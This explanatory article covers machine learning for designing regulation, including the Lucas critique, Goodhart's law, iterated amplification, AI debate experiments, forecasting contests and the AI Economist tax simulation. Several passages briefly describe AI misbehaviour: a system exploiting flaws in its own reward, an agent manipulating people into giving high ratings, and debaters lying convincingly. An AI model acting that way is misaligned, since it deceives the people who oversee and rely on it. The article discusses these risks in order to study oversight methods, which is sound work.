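# Using machine learning to help design regulation for complex systems

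## Why rules for complex systems are hard to design

A regulation is a binding rule made by a public body, such as a limit on car emissions or a requirement that banks hold a certain amount of capital. Legislatures pass statutes, which include most tax law, and agencies then write regulations to fill in the detail. Many of these rules apply to complex systems, such as economies, road networks and power grids. These systems have many interacting parts, and nobody can work out their overall behaviour by studying each part separately. Judge and Elahi, in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*, describe the people and organisations in such a system as continuously adjusting to one another, and conclude that regulators can navigate the system but should give up the idea of controlling it.

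Since about 2018, researchers, and more recently government agencies, have tried to use machine learning for parts of this work. A machine learning program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. Whether machine learning helps depends on the part of the work.

### The work of writing a rule

A government that wants cars to burn less petrol has to settle on an objective, including how much extra cost to carmakers and buyers it will accept. It also has to predict how they will respond to the rule. Someone must then write the text, specifying which vehicles it covers, who measures them, and what fuel-economy figure they must reach. Lawyers check that the legislature gave the agency power to make such a rule and that the rule does not contradict others already in force. Before the rule is issued, a careful drafter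 reads it as a carmaker's engineers will, looking for loopholes, which are ways to satisfy the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. Results come in after some years, and the government revises the rule.

For more than three decades, Japan has set lower fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, because a single target would cost the makers of large cars far more to meet. The target falls in steps, so a carmaker can get an easier target for a car just short of a step by adding a little weight. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) found that cars were bunched around the steps, and estimated that the rule had led carmakers to add an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese vehicles. The added weight makes these cars burn more fuel, which the rule was meant to reduce.

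In the United States, agencies do much of this work through notice and comment, a procedure Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), an agency first publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments, and it publishes the final rule with its responses and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews any rule that counts as "significant" before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is. For economically significant rules, the agency must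 also show that the benefits justify the costs. This review generally takes up to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). People harmed by a rule can go to court, where judges may strike it down if, for instance, the agency acted arbitrarily. An agency may not decide by counting supporters and opponents among the comments, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). For October 2026 alone, Leahey's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) reported 234 final rules, 139 proposed rules and 694 comment periods that closed.

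### People respond to the rule

The best-known account of why a rule's effects are hard to predict comes from macroeconomics. In the early 1970s economists compared policies by running them through large statistical models that they had fitted to past data. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper of 1976, wrote the general form of such a model as

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

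Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does along with other outside influences, ε is random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data and then treat as fixed. To compare two policies, the analyst runs F with two different series of x. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same when x changes, and Lucas argued, in what economists call the Lucas critique, that it generally does not. θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so θ depends on the policy.

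One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the pattern in past data by which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. Suppose that sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level, and produce more when they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own. In Lucas's model, output then departs from its trend by

output − trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

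with k a positive number. While average inflation holds steady, so does expected inflation, and a statistician who plots output against inflation sees a stable trade-off. It looks like a menu. If the government picks a permanently higher rate of inflation from it, people come to expect that rate, the difference in brackets goes back to zero on average, and the extra output disappears.

Lucas also estimated how large such errors can be, using the example of a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. An earlier study had in effect assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But firms that expect it to lapse have a reason to buy while it is available. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, Lucas calculated a response about 4.5 times as large as the earlier assumption implied, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower the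 ratio somewhat.

Lucas thought the models of his day made good short-term forecasts and would improve, but he argued that this success was no evidence of how accurate they would be under a policy nobody had tried. The same caution applies to any machine-learning model with an impressive record on past data. Lucas proposed studying fixed, public rules, because outsiders can predict people's responses only when those people know what policy they are responding to. Policy makers who want to forecast citizens' reactions, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence".

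### Evidence that comes late and proves little

Some effects of a policy take longer to appear than others. Lucas noted that the Phillips curves of the early 1970s gave a roughly correct forecast of the first phase of that period's inflation, but missed the worse trade-off between inflation and unemployment that it then led to. A government that judged its policy on the first few quarters would have considered it a success.

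The effects of a rule can be hard to determine even after they have occurred. In 1989 Mexico City banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday each week, set by the last digit of the licence plate. The ban covered 460,000 vehicles a day, according to Resources' *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*. In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, Davis (2008) compared readings from air-monitoring stations before and after the ban began and found no evidence that it had improved the air. He also found that the number of vehicles in circulation had risen. The obvious explanation is that a household with two cars banned on different days can drive every day, and the second car is often old and polluting.

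This became a standard cautionary tale, and it may be partly wrong. Every estimate of the ban's effect depends on a reconstruction of what would have happened in Mexico City without it. The first peer-reviewed study, published in 1997, fitted a model of petrol consumption to the years before the ban, used it to predict later consumption, and attributed the gap between the prediction and the higher actual figure to second cars. Guerra and Reyes (2021), in *Who drives, where, and when?*, reviewed 235 papers that mention licence-plate restrictions. They counted 145 that refer to the second-car explanation and only nine that test it directly, none with strong evidence that second cars do much to undermine such bans. In their own research on Mexico City, they found that exemptions offer another way around the ban. Wealthier households that drive a lot prefer to buy newer cars, which the city exempts,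 and two-thirds of the vehicles on the road on weekdays and Saturdays were exempt. The city can narrow the exemptions if they are the problem, but doing so might make things worse if the problem is second cars.

A medical researcher would settle such a question with a randomised trial. Governments can seldom run one, because a city has one atmosphere and a country usually has one fuel-economy rule at a time. Ito and Sallee could measure the distortion in Japan only because the government happened to have written its targets as steps, and they had to simulate a flat standard to compare the rule with one. American agencies also face a procedural obstacle, because they must change or repeal a rule through the same process that they used to make it, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) point out in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025),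 in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, put the average time for a rulemaking at four years. That figure is at best a rough guide, because it comes from just 16 rules that government auditors examined in 2009, which took from about one year to nearly 14. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues want Congress to authorise "policy sandboxes", in which regulators could adjust the settings of a rule under closer supervision than usual.

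### Interacting parts, competing aims, vague words

On a Friday afternoon in August 2019, lightning set off a power cut in Britain. The transmission network's automatic response worked as intended, cutting off more than a million customers for about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also tripped the control systems on 60 commuter trains, and half of them needed a technician to come out and restart them. Judge and Elahi count 23 train evacuations and 371 cancellations. Britain has separate regulators for electricity and railways, and this failure fell between their responsibilities.

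Even a single rule can involve competing aims. The extra weight of Japanese cars makes them more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars, and Ito and Sallee estimate the resulting loss at around $1 billion a year. But in their simulations, weight-based targets did better overall than a flat standard when carmakers could not trade compliance with one another, because the targets spread the cost of compliance more evenly. A flat standard with trading did better still. So the government was, explicitly or not, weighing fuel use, safety and cost to industry against one another.

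Rules are also hard to word, because drafters cannot foresee every way their language will be read. US agencies may skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Congress never defined good cause. Courts have treated it essentially as an emergency provision, but Hart-Curran and Kranz describe an administration that regularly invokes it to repeal or amend rules without public comment. Agencies relied on it heavily before that. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that they cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from 2013 to January 2025, which are rules that take effect first and invite comments afterwards. A neighbouring exception covers matters relating to "grants". In December 2025 the Department of Justice used it to rescind, without any comment period,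 the parts of its civil rights regulations that covered unintentional discrimination, arguing that the underlying statute sets conditions for receiving federal money. Hart-Curran and Kranz doubt that Congress meant the exception to reach so far. More precise wording has a drawback too, because people learn to get around precise limits.

### What a learning system learns from

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, meaning labels, scores or rewards that measure how well it did. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a numerical reward, and over many trials the system shifts towards whatever earned more. No government can try ten thousand tax schedules on its population, so researchers who apply the method to policy train the system in a simulation, and what it learns is only as good as that simulation. Guerra and Reyes give a serious example of this problem from ordinary traffic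 modelling. One study reported that licence-plate restrictions in the Chinese city of Hangzhou cut vehicle travel and pollution by 7% to 10%, but it had assumed at the outset that the restrictions reduced driving by 20% in the restricted zone and hours.

A language model learns from very large amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next, and developers usually then train it further on ratings of its replies. Given a prompt, it can draft a regulation or summarise a large set of comments without a simulation, but someone has to judge whether the draft is any good.

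In both cases the signal is almost always a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people really want. A rater's approval is used in place of accuracy, for example, and national income in place of welfare. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Japan a car's weight was a fair indication of how hard it would be for the carmaker to meet a fuel standard, but the government tied the standard to weight, which gave carmakers a reason to change the weight of their cars. The Lucas critique is much the same idea applied to forecasting. A pattern in past behaviour stops holding when policy comes to depend on it.

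A learning system can run into Goodhart's law through trial and error alone. If some actions earn a high reward without serving the real purpose, trial and error tends to find them, because it favors whatever scores well. When such a system designs rules, the problem can arise at two levels, because the system may exploit flaws in its own reward and the people who live under its rules will look for flaws in the rules.

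### Questions of fact and questions of value

How much weight carmakers will add under this rule is a factual question, though a hard one. Whether a given saving of petrol is worth a given number of additional road deaths is a value question, which no amount of data can settle. The two are easy to confuse because analysts often build the answer to the value question into a formula. Ito and Sallee's $1 billion figure depends on a "value of a statistical life", a sum of money that economists attach to a small reduction in many people's risk of death. A reader could therefore reject the total even if the estimate of extra weight were exactly right.

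Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief on proposals to regulate AI, makes a related distinction between rules that fail to fix the problem they address and rules that conflict with other things a society values. It also warns that turning a principle such as "fairness" into a working requirement involves value judgments and is sometimes technically infeasible.

The distinction between questions of fact and questions of value matters for machine learning because their training signals come from different sources. For a question of fact, the signal eventually comes from observed outcomes, though these may arrive years late and leave the cause in dispute. For a question of value, it must come from people, who can vote, rate outcomes or choose a formula for the system to maximise. A system can become very good at maximising a formula even if nobody has given a reason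 to prefer that formula to another.

### When checking is easier than producing

When real-world feedback isn't quickly available, a person or another program has to judge the system's output. It then matters a great deal whether judging the output is easier than producing it, as it often is. For example, a sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. Some rule-writing tasks are also easier to check than to do. Anyone with the statute book can confirm that a provision cited in a draft exists, and a program can run a tax formula over every income to see whether anyone ends up poorer by earning more.

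Confirming that a rule has a loophole is far easier than showing that it has none, which would require ruling out everything that anyone might try. Mexico City's ban kept cars off the road on certain days according to their licence plates, and drivers could get around it with a second car. Someone had to think of that, but checking the two plates against a calendar was then enough to confirm that it satisfied the wording of the ban. Confirming a loophole doesn't establish how many people will use it, which researchers still dispute.

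Predictions about a whole system are usually as hard to check as to make. In 2008 Mexico City extended its driving ban to Saturdays, which was supposed to cut air pollution by about 15%. A later study found "little evidence" of any improvement, as Quartz's *Cities are prohibiting cars to clean up the air* reported. To check the 15% figure beforehand, an official would have needed a model of how drivers behave, and could have used that model to produce the figure without help. Summaries pose a smaller version of the same problem, because someone has to go back to the original text to find out what a summary of several thousand public comments has left out.

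One way round this is decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their answers to complete the whole. It helps most with checkable subtasks, whose results a person or program can verify with less effort than redoing the work. Iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal for training AI on tasks too large for any person to judge, relies on splitting tasks in this way. The British power cut is a reason for some caution about decomposition. An engineer who checked only the transmission network's response would have passed it, because it worked as intended. The trouble started in the interaction between the network and the software on the trains.

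## Breaking a policy problem into parts that people can check

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts machine-learning tasks by where their training signal could come from. A program can provide the signal for Go by working out who won, and people can provide it for photographs by labelling them. Nobody can readily provide one for making economic policy or designing a transit system, two of the tasks the paper calls "beyond human scale". One person can't do such a task alone or take in enough information to judge whether a machine has done it well.

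Waiting to see how a city's transit system turns out would delay each result by about ten years. The usual shortcut is a quicker proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, but an agent might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues instead propose iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

### How iterated amplification works

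The method involves a human expert, H, and a model in training, X. H can put questions to several copies of X, and the notation Amplify^H(X) stands for H and those copies working together. They answer a question Q in four steps, and a fifth step trains the model:

1. H thinks of a smaller question, Q1, whose answer would help with Q.
2. A copy of X answers it.
3. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, and continues until H has asked a fixed number of them.
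4. H uses the subanswers to write an answer, A, to the original question.
5. The developers train X to produce A directly when it receives Q, without the steps in between.

The cycle then starts again with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions H could answer alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave simple subquestions to X and answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too.

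Suppose H asks five subquestions each time and X copies perfectly. Once X can do what H does alone, H and five copies of X do the work of six people. Once X learns to match that, H and five copies of X do the work of 31 people, and after another round they do the work of 156. Real copying is imperfect, but this growth is why Christiano and colleagues hope to produce a model that approximates an "exponentially large team" of copies of H.

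A person can't take part in all of these exchanges, so the developers also train a second model, H', to predict what H would do. It learns from records of H's work, each containing a question, the subquestions and subanswers, and the final answer. H' stands in for H, and Amplify^H'(X) produces the question-and-answer pairs that X learns from. H' needs relatively few examples because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. But H must keep providing new ones, because X's subanswers change as X improves, and H' has to learn how H responds to them.

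H doesn't have to read all of a hundred-page design document to answer a question about its largest risks. H can split the question into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the document, until each piece depends on an isolated fact. That would be useful in rulemaking, where the documents are often far longer.

The only standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. Those choices usually require value judgements as well as facts, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn the values along with the skill. This is awkward for public policy, because whoever plays H decides how much a shorter commute is worth compared with a quieter street, and that decision ends up inside a trained model instead of in a formula that a council could argue about.

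### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, X receives a table that maps each of 64 items to an item in the same set, and has to work out where an item ends up after dozens of moves. H can easily split a question about 40 moves by asking where the item lands after 20, and then where *that* item lands after 20 more. The other tasks were finding the shortest route between two points in a network, tracing an item to the label of its group, working out the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, and adding up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern.

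The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks. It needed at worst modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples from the expert of how to split a question, depending on the task, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

Accuracy fell slightly with each layer of splitting, because the system has to get several subquestions right to get the original question right. If five subanswers each have an independent 98% chance of being correct, and the final answer needs all five to be correct, it will be correct about 90% of the time.

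These experiments provide very little evidence about policy. A hand-coded algorithm played the part of H, so no person split a problem into parts, and Christiano and colleagues write that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The toy tasks are also unusually easy to split. The lowest-level questions, such as where the table sends item 12, get a correct answer every time, whereas a city's count of its bus passengers contains errors. The answers also combine exactly, since twenty moves followed by twenty moves are always forty moves, but the effects of two transport policies may not add up in this way.

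### Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre?

To show what a realistic split might look like, Christiano and colleagues sketched one for comparing two designs for a transit system. H would ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then break these down further, into questions such as how much capacity each design has at the main bottlenecks and what comparable projects cost. An imaginary city that is thinking of charging drivers to enter its centre could start with these eight questions:

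| Subquestion | How someone could check the answer | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| How many vehicles enter the centre each day? | Recount them from camera footage at a sample of entry points | Fact |
| Does the law allow the city to impose a charge? | Have a lawyer read the provisions that the answer cites | Fact, with some legal judgement |
| What will the cameras and billing cost? | Compare the estimate with what other cities paid | Fact |
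| How many car trips will a charge of a given size remove? | Compare with cities that already charge, or wait until the charge starts | Fact |
| Do the buses have room for people who stop driving? | Compare passenger counts with capacity, hour by hour | Fact |
| Which households will pay the most? | Rerun the calculation on travel-survey data | Fact |
| How could drivers avoid the charge? | Test each suggested dodge against the draft rules | Fact, though the list may be incomplete |
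| How much extra cost to poorer drivers is acceptable in return for faster journeys and cleaner air? | No check exists; voters or their representatives decide | Value |

A clerk could verify a sample of the vehicle count in an afternoon. The number of trips the charge will remove is much harder to check, and several other answers depend on it. Someone checking the answer about buses can confirm that 400 spare places an hour are enough for 300 extra passengers, but the 300 comes from the unverified estimate of trips removed.

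The factual rows depend on value judgements too. An analyst who ranks households by how much they pay may put rich ones at the top, because they drive more. Ranking them by the share of income they pay could easily reverse the order. Choosing which questions to list is also a judgement. This list has no question about hospital patients who can't take a bus, and every answer in the table could pass its check without anyone noticing the omission.

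### When the parts interact

Suppose the city is also considering extra buses. The numbers here are invented. The charge alone would remove 15,000 car trips a day and the buses alone 5,000, but the two together would remove 30,000. An analyst who gives each measure to a separate copy of a model and adds the answers gets 20,000, which is a third too low.

The missing 10,000 trips come from people who need both a reason to stop driving and another way to travel. They keep driving if the city introduces only the charge, because no bus suits them, or if it adds only the buses, because driving costs no more than before.

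effect of both = charge alone + buses alone + interaction

30,000 = 15,000 + 5,000 + 10,000

Both separate answers are correct and would pass any check. But if the city has to remove 25,000 trips to meet a pollution limit, adding the two answers would lead it to reject a package that would have worked. The sum can also be too high. If the charge and the buses would each persuade the same drivers not to drive, those drivers are counted twice.

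A careful H could avoid the mistake, because each subquestion can build on earlier answers. After learning that the charge removes 15,000 trips, H could ask how many more the buses would remove with the charge in place. The correct answer is another 15,000, three times what the buses achieve alone, and the two answers now add up to the correct total. But H has to suspect an interaction to ask about it, and the new question is no easier to check than the original one. Ten measures also make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, any of which could interact.

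A more general objection, familiar from the study of complex systems, is that interactions are most of what matters in such a system, so taking it apart destroys what the analyst wanted to understand. Christiano and colleagues reply that even a poor split is enough if H and the copies do better together than one copy does alone. Even a 10% improvement would give X something to learn from. They add that coordinating copies of a model is in some ways easier than managing people. The copies can work one after another if a task won't divide into parallel jobs, and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. Human organisations have these problems and still often outperform individuals. X also doesn't keep the decomposition it learned from, and may come to treat the problem as a whole.

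This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting is inefficient, but a weaker one to the worry that splitting can make an answer worse. A planner with long experience of buses might guess 27,000 without splitting anything, and that guess would be more accurate than the sum of two perfect subanswers. Training X on the sum would teach it the wrong number, and because the method has no outside measure of a good answer, nobody would discover the error until the buses were running. The comparison with organisations also overlooks that a transport department does better than a lone planner partly because it sees how its last scheme turned out.

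Uncertainty creates a related problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider whether AI systems could help to assess the safety of other AI systems. They argue that some subtasks will still need difficult judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. For example, ten research papers that support the same conclusion are weaker evidence than they seem if they all share one doubtful assumption.

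The same thing could happen with the congestion charge, because forecasts of traffic, revenue and air quality might all use one estimate of how strongly drivers respond to price. If each forecast had a 20% chance of being badly wrong and the errors were independent, all three would be badly wrong together less than 1% of the time. If they were all badly wrong whenever the shared estimate was, that would happen 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition useful as long as people find each part easier to judge than the whole. Nobody knows how often that is true, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

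### Trying decomposition with people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a form of decomposition in which people answered some of the subtasks. They used it only on the questions where the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was lowest. The model split each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was low, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer.

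The results varied widely. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that people could look up, where the parts were fairly independent. It fell by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. On three tests of spotting deception it didn't change, apparently because the model had split up the wrong thing. It turned a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening, none of which was to check whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A model that split a congestion-charge proposal chapter by chapter could similarly leave out the question of whether the city needs a charge.

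On the full test of 952 questions, the combined system got 69.2% right and the model by itself got 68.9%, but the model answered most of the questions alone even in the combined system. The large swings are based on few questions, because Xu and colleagues collected answers to subtasks for only 191 questions across eight datasets. Their participants were members of the public, who had little chance of correcting a model on graduate-level science, though experts might do better.

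Laying out the parts of a problem clearly may increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. One interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt surer of their judgements, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An official who checks eight subanswers about a congestion charge might likewise feel surer without judging the policy more accurately.

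### Letting two models argue

A person who splits a question may overlook an interaction between the parts, and in iterated amplification nobody has a particular reason to point it out. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers to a question, so each has a reason to point out what the other missed. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

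If one model defended the figure of 20,000 fewer car trips, its opponent could win by pointing to the drivers who need both the charge and the buses before they stop driving. The judge could check that point without going through the whole analysis. The judge would still have to tell whether the point was sound, because a debater could also invent an interaction that doesn't exist.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from AI advisers that could cite relevant sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers argued opposite sides, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% when one adviser argued for a side that the researchers had picked at random. Among people with mainstream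 views, a single adviser turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The study divided 507 participants among five set-ups. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again failed to help. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would achieve and finished only modestly above it, which makes the gain less impressive. Pooling several people's verdicts after a debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

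In both experiments the researchers assigned the single adviser its side, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A model that argues for the answer it would give anyway is a tougher comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used that comparison in two studies with people, and found that neither opposing arguments nor research guidance written by a model did better than consulting one model. Experts considered much of the guidance unhelpful, so better guidance might have done better. Even so, an agency that already gets honest answers from a good model shouldn't assume that adding an opponent will improve its decisions.

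Agencies with thousands of questions to settle would be tempted to use a cheaper model as the judge, but debate has had mixed results with weaker judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, hearing a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a small open model from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another criticised it or agreed. Debate helped in three of the pairings, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

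Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave almost all of the benefit they measured, and further rounds of rebuttal made no detectable difference. This suggests a short routine for policy analysis, in which one model writes a draft, another critiques it, and a person checks the critique. But a programming solution either passes its tests or fails them, and in all of these debate experiments the researchers had an answer key for scoring the judges. Nobody has an answer key for the congestion charge, so judges of that policy can't be scored the same way.

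### Forecasts that events can score

A forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen, and once the outcome is known, a formula scores the forecast against it. This makes forecasting one of the few parts of policy analysis with a training signal that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, against a team of professional human forecasters. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score against the professionals is

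100 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the bots gave to the outcome that occurred, and q is the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a draw. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat the ten best bots that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question. That is like the difference between giving the right outcome a probability of 60% and giving it 59.8%. It is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like 60% against 49%. People still held the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

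The Forecasting Research Institute had announced a similar result in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new models with predictions that people had made in 2024. That is a fair complaint about the benchmark, and the institute had acknowledged the problem itself. The complaint doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says he now thinks language models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't.

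A city could use such forecasts for parts of its plan, such as how many people will ride a new bus route next month or whether the contractor will install the cameras on time. Within weeks, it would know which models to trust on questions of that kind. The council's main question, how many fewer cars will enter the centre if it adopts the charge, is harder to score. If the council votes against the charge, the city will never find out. If it votes in favour, the city can count the cars that enter, but has to estimate how many would have entered without the charge, as researchers had to in Mexico City.

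Even an accurate forecast can mislead the council. Suppose the council will approve the charge only if a new railway line opens first. A forecaster who predicts light traffic if there is a charge may then be right because of the railway, and the council couldn't tell from the forecast what the charge itself does. To isolate the effect of the charge, the forecaster would have to predict what would happen if the council adopted it with everything else unchanged, and nobody could check that prediction against a real outcome.

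Questions in forecasting contests usually resolve within months, but people may take years to respond to a charge by changing their car, job or home. Forecasters also build their records under existing rules, so a good record may not carry over to predictions about new rules (the Lucas critique).

Researchers could come closest to a fair test by having models forecast traffic in other cities where the council has already scheduled a charge, then scoring the forecasts after the charge begins. Past charges would make a poorer test because the models' training data may include the results.

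## The AI Economist: learning tax rates in a simulated economy

A researcher can rerun a simulated economy millions of times with different rules, whereas a city can introduce a congestion charge only once. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used such a simulation to study income tax. Tax rates are hard to set because people change what they do when the rules change, as they did in response to Japan's fuel-economy targets. The researchers, most of them at the software company Salesforce, simulated workers, or agents, that learn by trial and error how to do best for themselves after tax. Meanwhile, a planner learns which tax rates give the best result for the agents as a group. The researchers call this two-level reinforcement learning because one learner sets the rules under which the others learn.

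### Wood, stone and houses

The main test economy in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) is called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and can sell them to one another through an auction. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years of 100 steps each. Every action takes labour, from 0.05 units for a trade to 2.1 for building a house.

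Nobody assigns the agents jobs. Those with little building skill learn to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build. Each agent tries to maximise its utility,

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the number of coins it has after tax, L is the labour it has done so far, and η is 0.23. Because η is positive, each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before. For an agent that already has 1,000 coins, another is worth about 0.2 units of utility. If it earns 20 coins per house, one more house brings about 4.1 units and costs 2.1 in building labour, so it should build. With a 70% tax on that income it keeps 6 coins. In an economy of four agents that share tax revenue equally, it also gets back a quarter of the 14 coins it paid. The total of 9.5 coins is worth about 1.9 units, so it should stop.

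In a country of millions, a taxpayer gets back practically none of her own tax, so a given tax rate discourages work more than it does among four agents.

### The tax schedule and the planner's objective

At the start of each tax year the planner chooses a rate, τ, for each of seven income brackets. The tax on an income z is

T(z) = τ₁ × (income in bracket 1) + … + τ₇ × (income in bracket 7)

The researchers took the bracket boundaries from US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. At the US rates they used for comparison, an agent earning 100 coins pays 10% on the first 9.7, 12% on the next 29.8, 22% on the next 44.7 and 24% on the last 15.8, about 18.2 coins in all. The planner can set each bracket's rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, giving about 1.8 billion possible schedules. It receives data on incomes, possessions and market prices, but not on agents' skill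 levels.

The planner's reward at each step is the change in a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one number. Apart from a slight discount on later steps, maximising these rewards means maximising welfare at the end of the run. Zheng and colleagues tried two formulas. One, which they call utilitarian, is a weighted average of the agents' utilities that gives poorer agents more weight. (A traditional utilitarian would count everyone equally.) The other is

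welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini

for N agents. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. To calculate it, take the gap between every pair of agents, counting each pair twice, add up the gaps, and divide by 2N times the total number of coins. Equality comes out at 1 if everyone has the same amount and at 0 if one agent has everything.

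Suppose four agents earn 10, 10, 20 and 60 coins. The income gaps between the six pairs of agents add up to 160, or 320 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 100 gives a Gini index of 0.4. Equality is then 1 − 4/3 × 0.4, or 0.467, and multiplying by the total of 100 coins gives a score of 46.7. The table compares this with a flat 30% tax, with the revenue shared equally, under different assumptions about the top earner.

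| Case | Coins after tax and sharing | Total | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 10, 20, 60 | 100 | 0.467 | 46.7 |
| 30% tax, nobody changes behaviour | 14.5, 14.5, 21.5, 49.5 | 100 | 0.627 | 62.7 |
| 30% tax, top earner cuts income to 40 | 13, 13, 20, 34 | 80 | 0.708 | 56.7 |
| 30% tax, top earner cuts income to 20 | 11.5, 11.5, 18.5, 18.5 | 60 | 0.844 | 50.7 |

A planner that ignored people's reactions would predict 62.7, but the actual result might be 56.7. The AI Economist therefore trains the agents along with the planner.

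In the last row, the economy has shrunk by 40%, yet the score is still higher than with no tax. For four people, multiplying equality by productivity is the same as adding up their coins with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, from poorest to richest. An extra coin for the richest person leaves the score unchanged, because the loss in equality cancels the gain in productivity. The richest person's income therefore raises the score only through the tax they pay. The score also leaves out the leisure that the top earner gains by working less. Some people would accept these consequences and others would find them outrageous, but few would guess them from the phrase "equality times productivity". Researchers have since tried learning the objective from people's votes instead of writing it down themselves.

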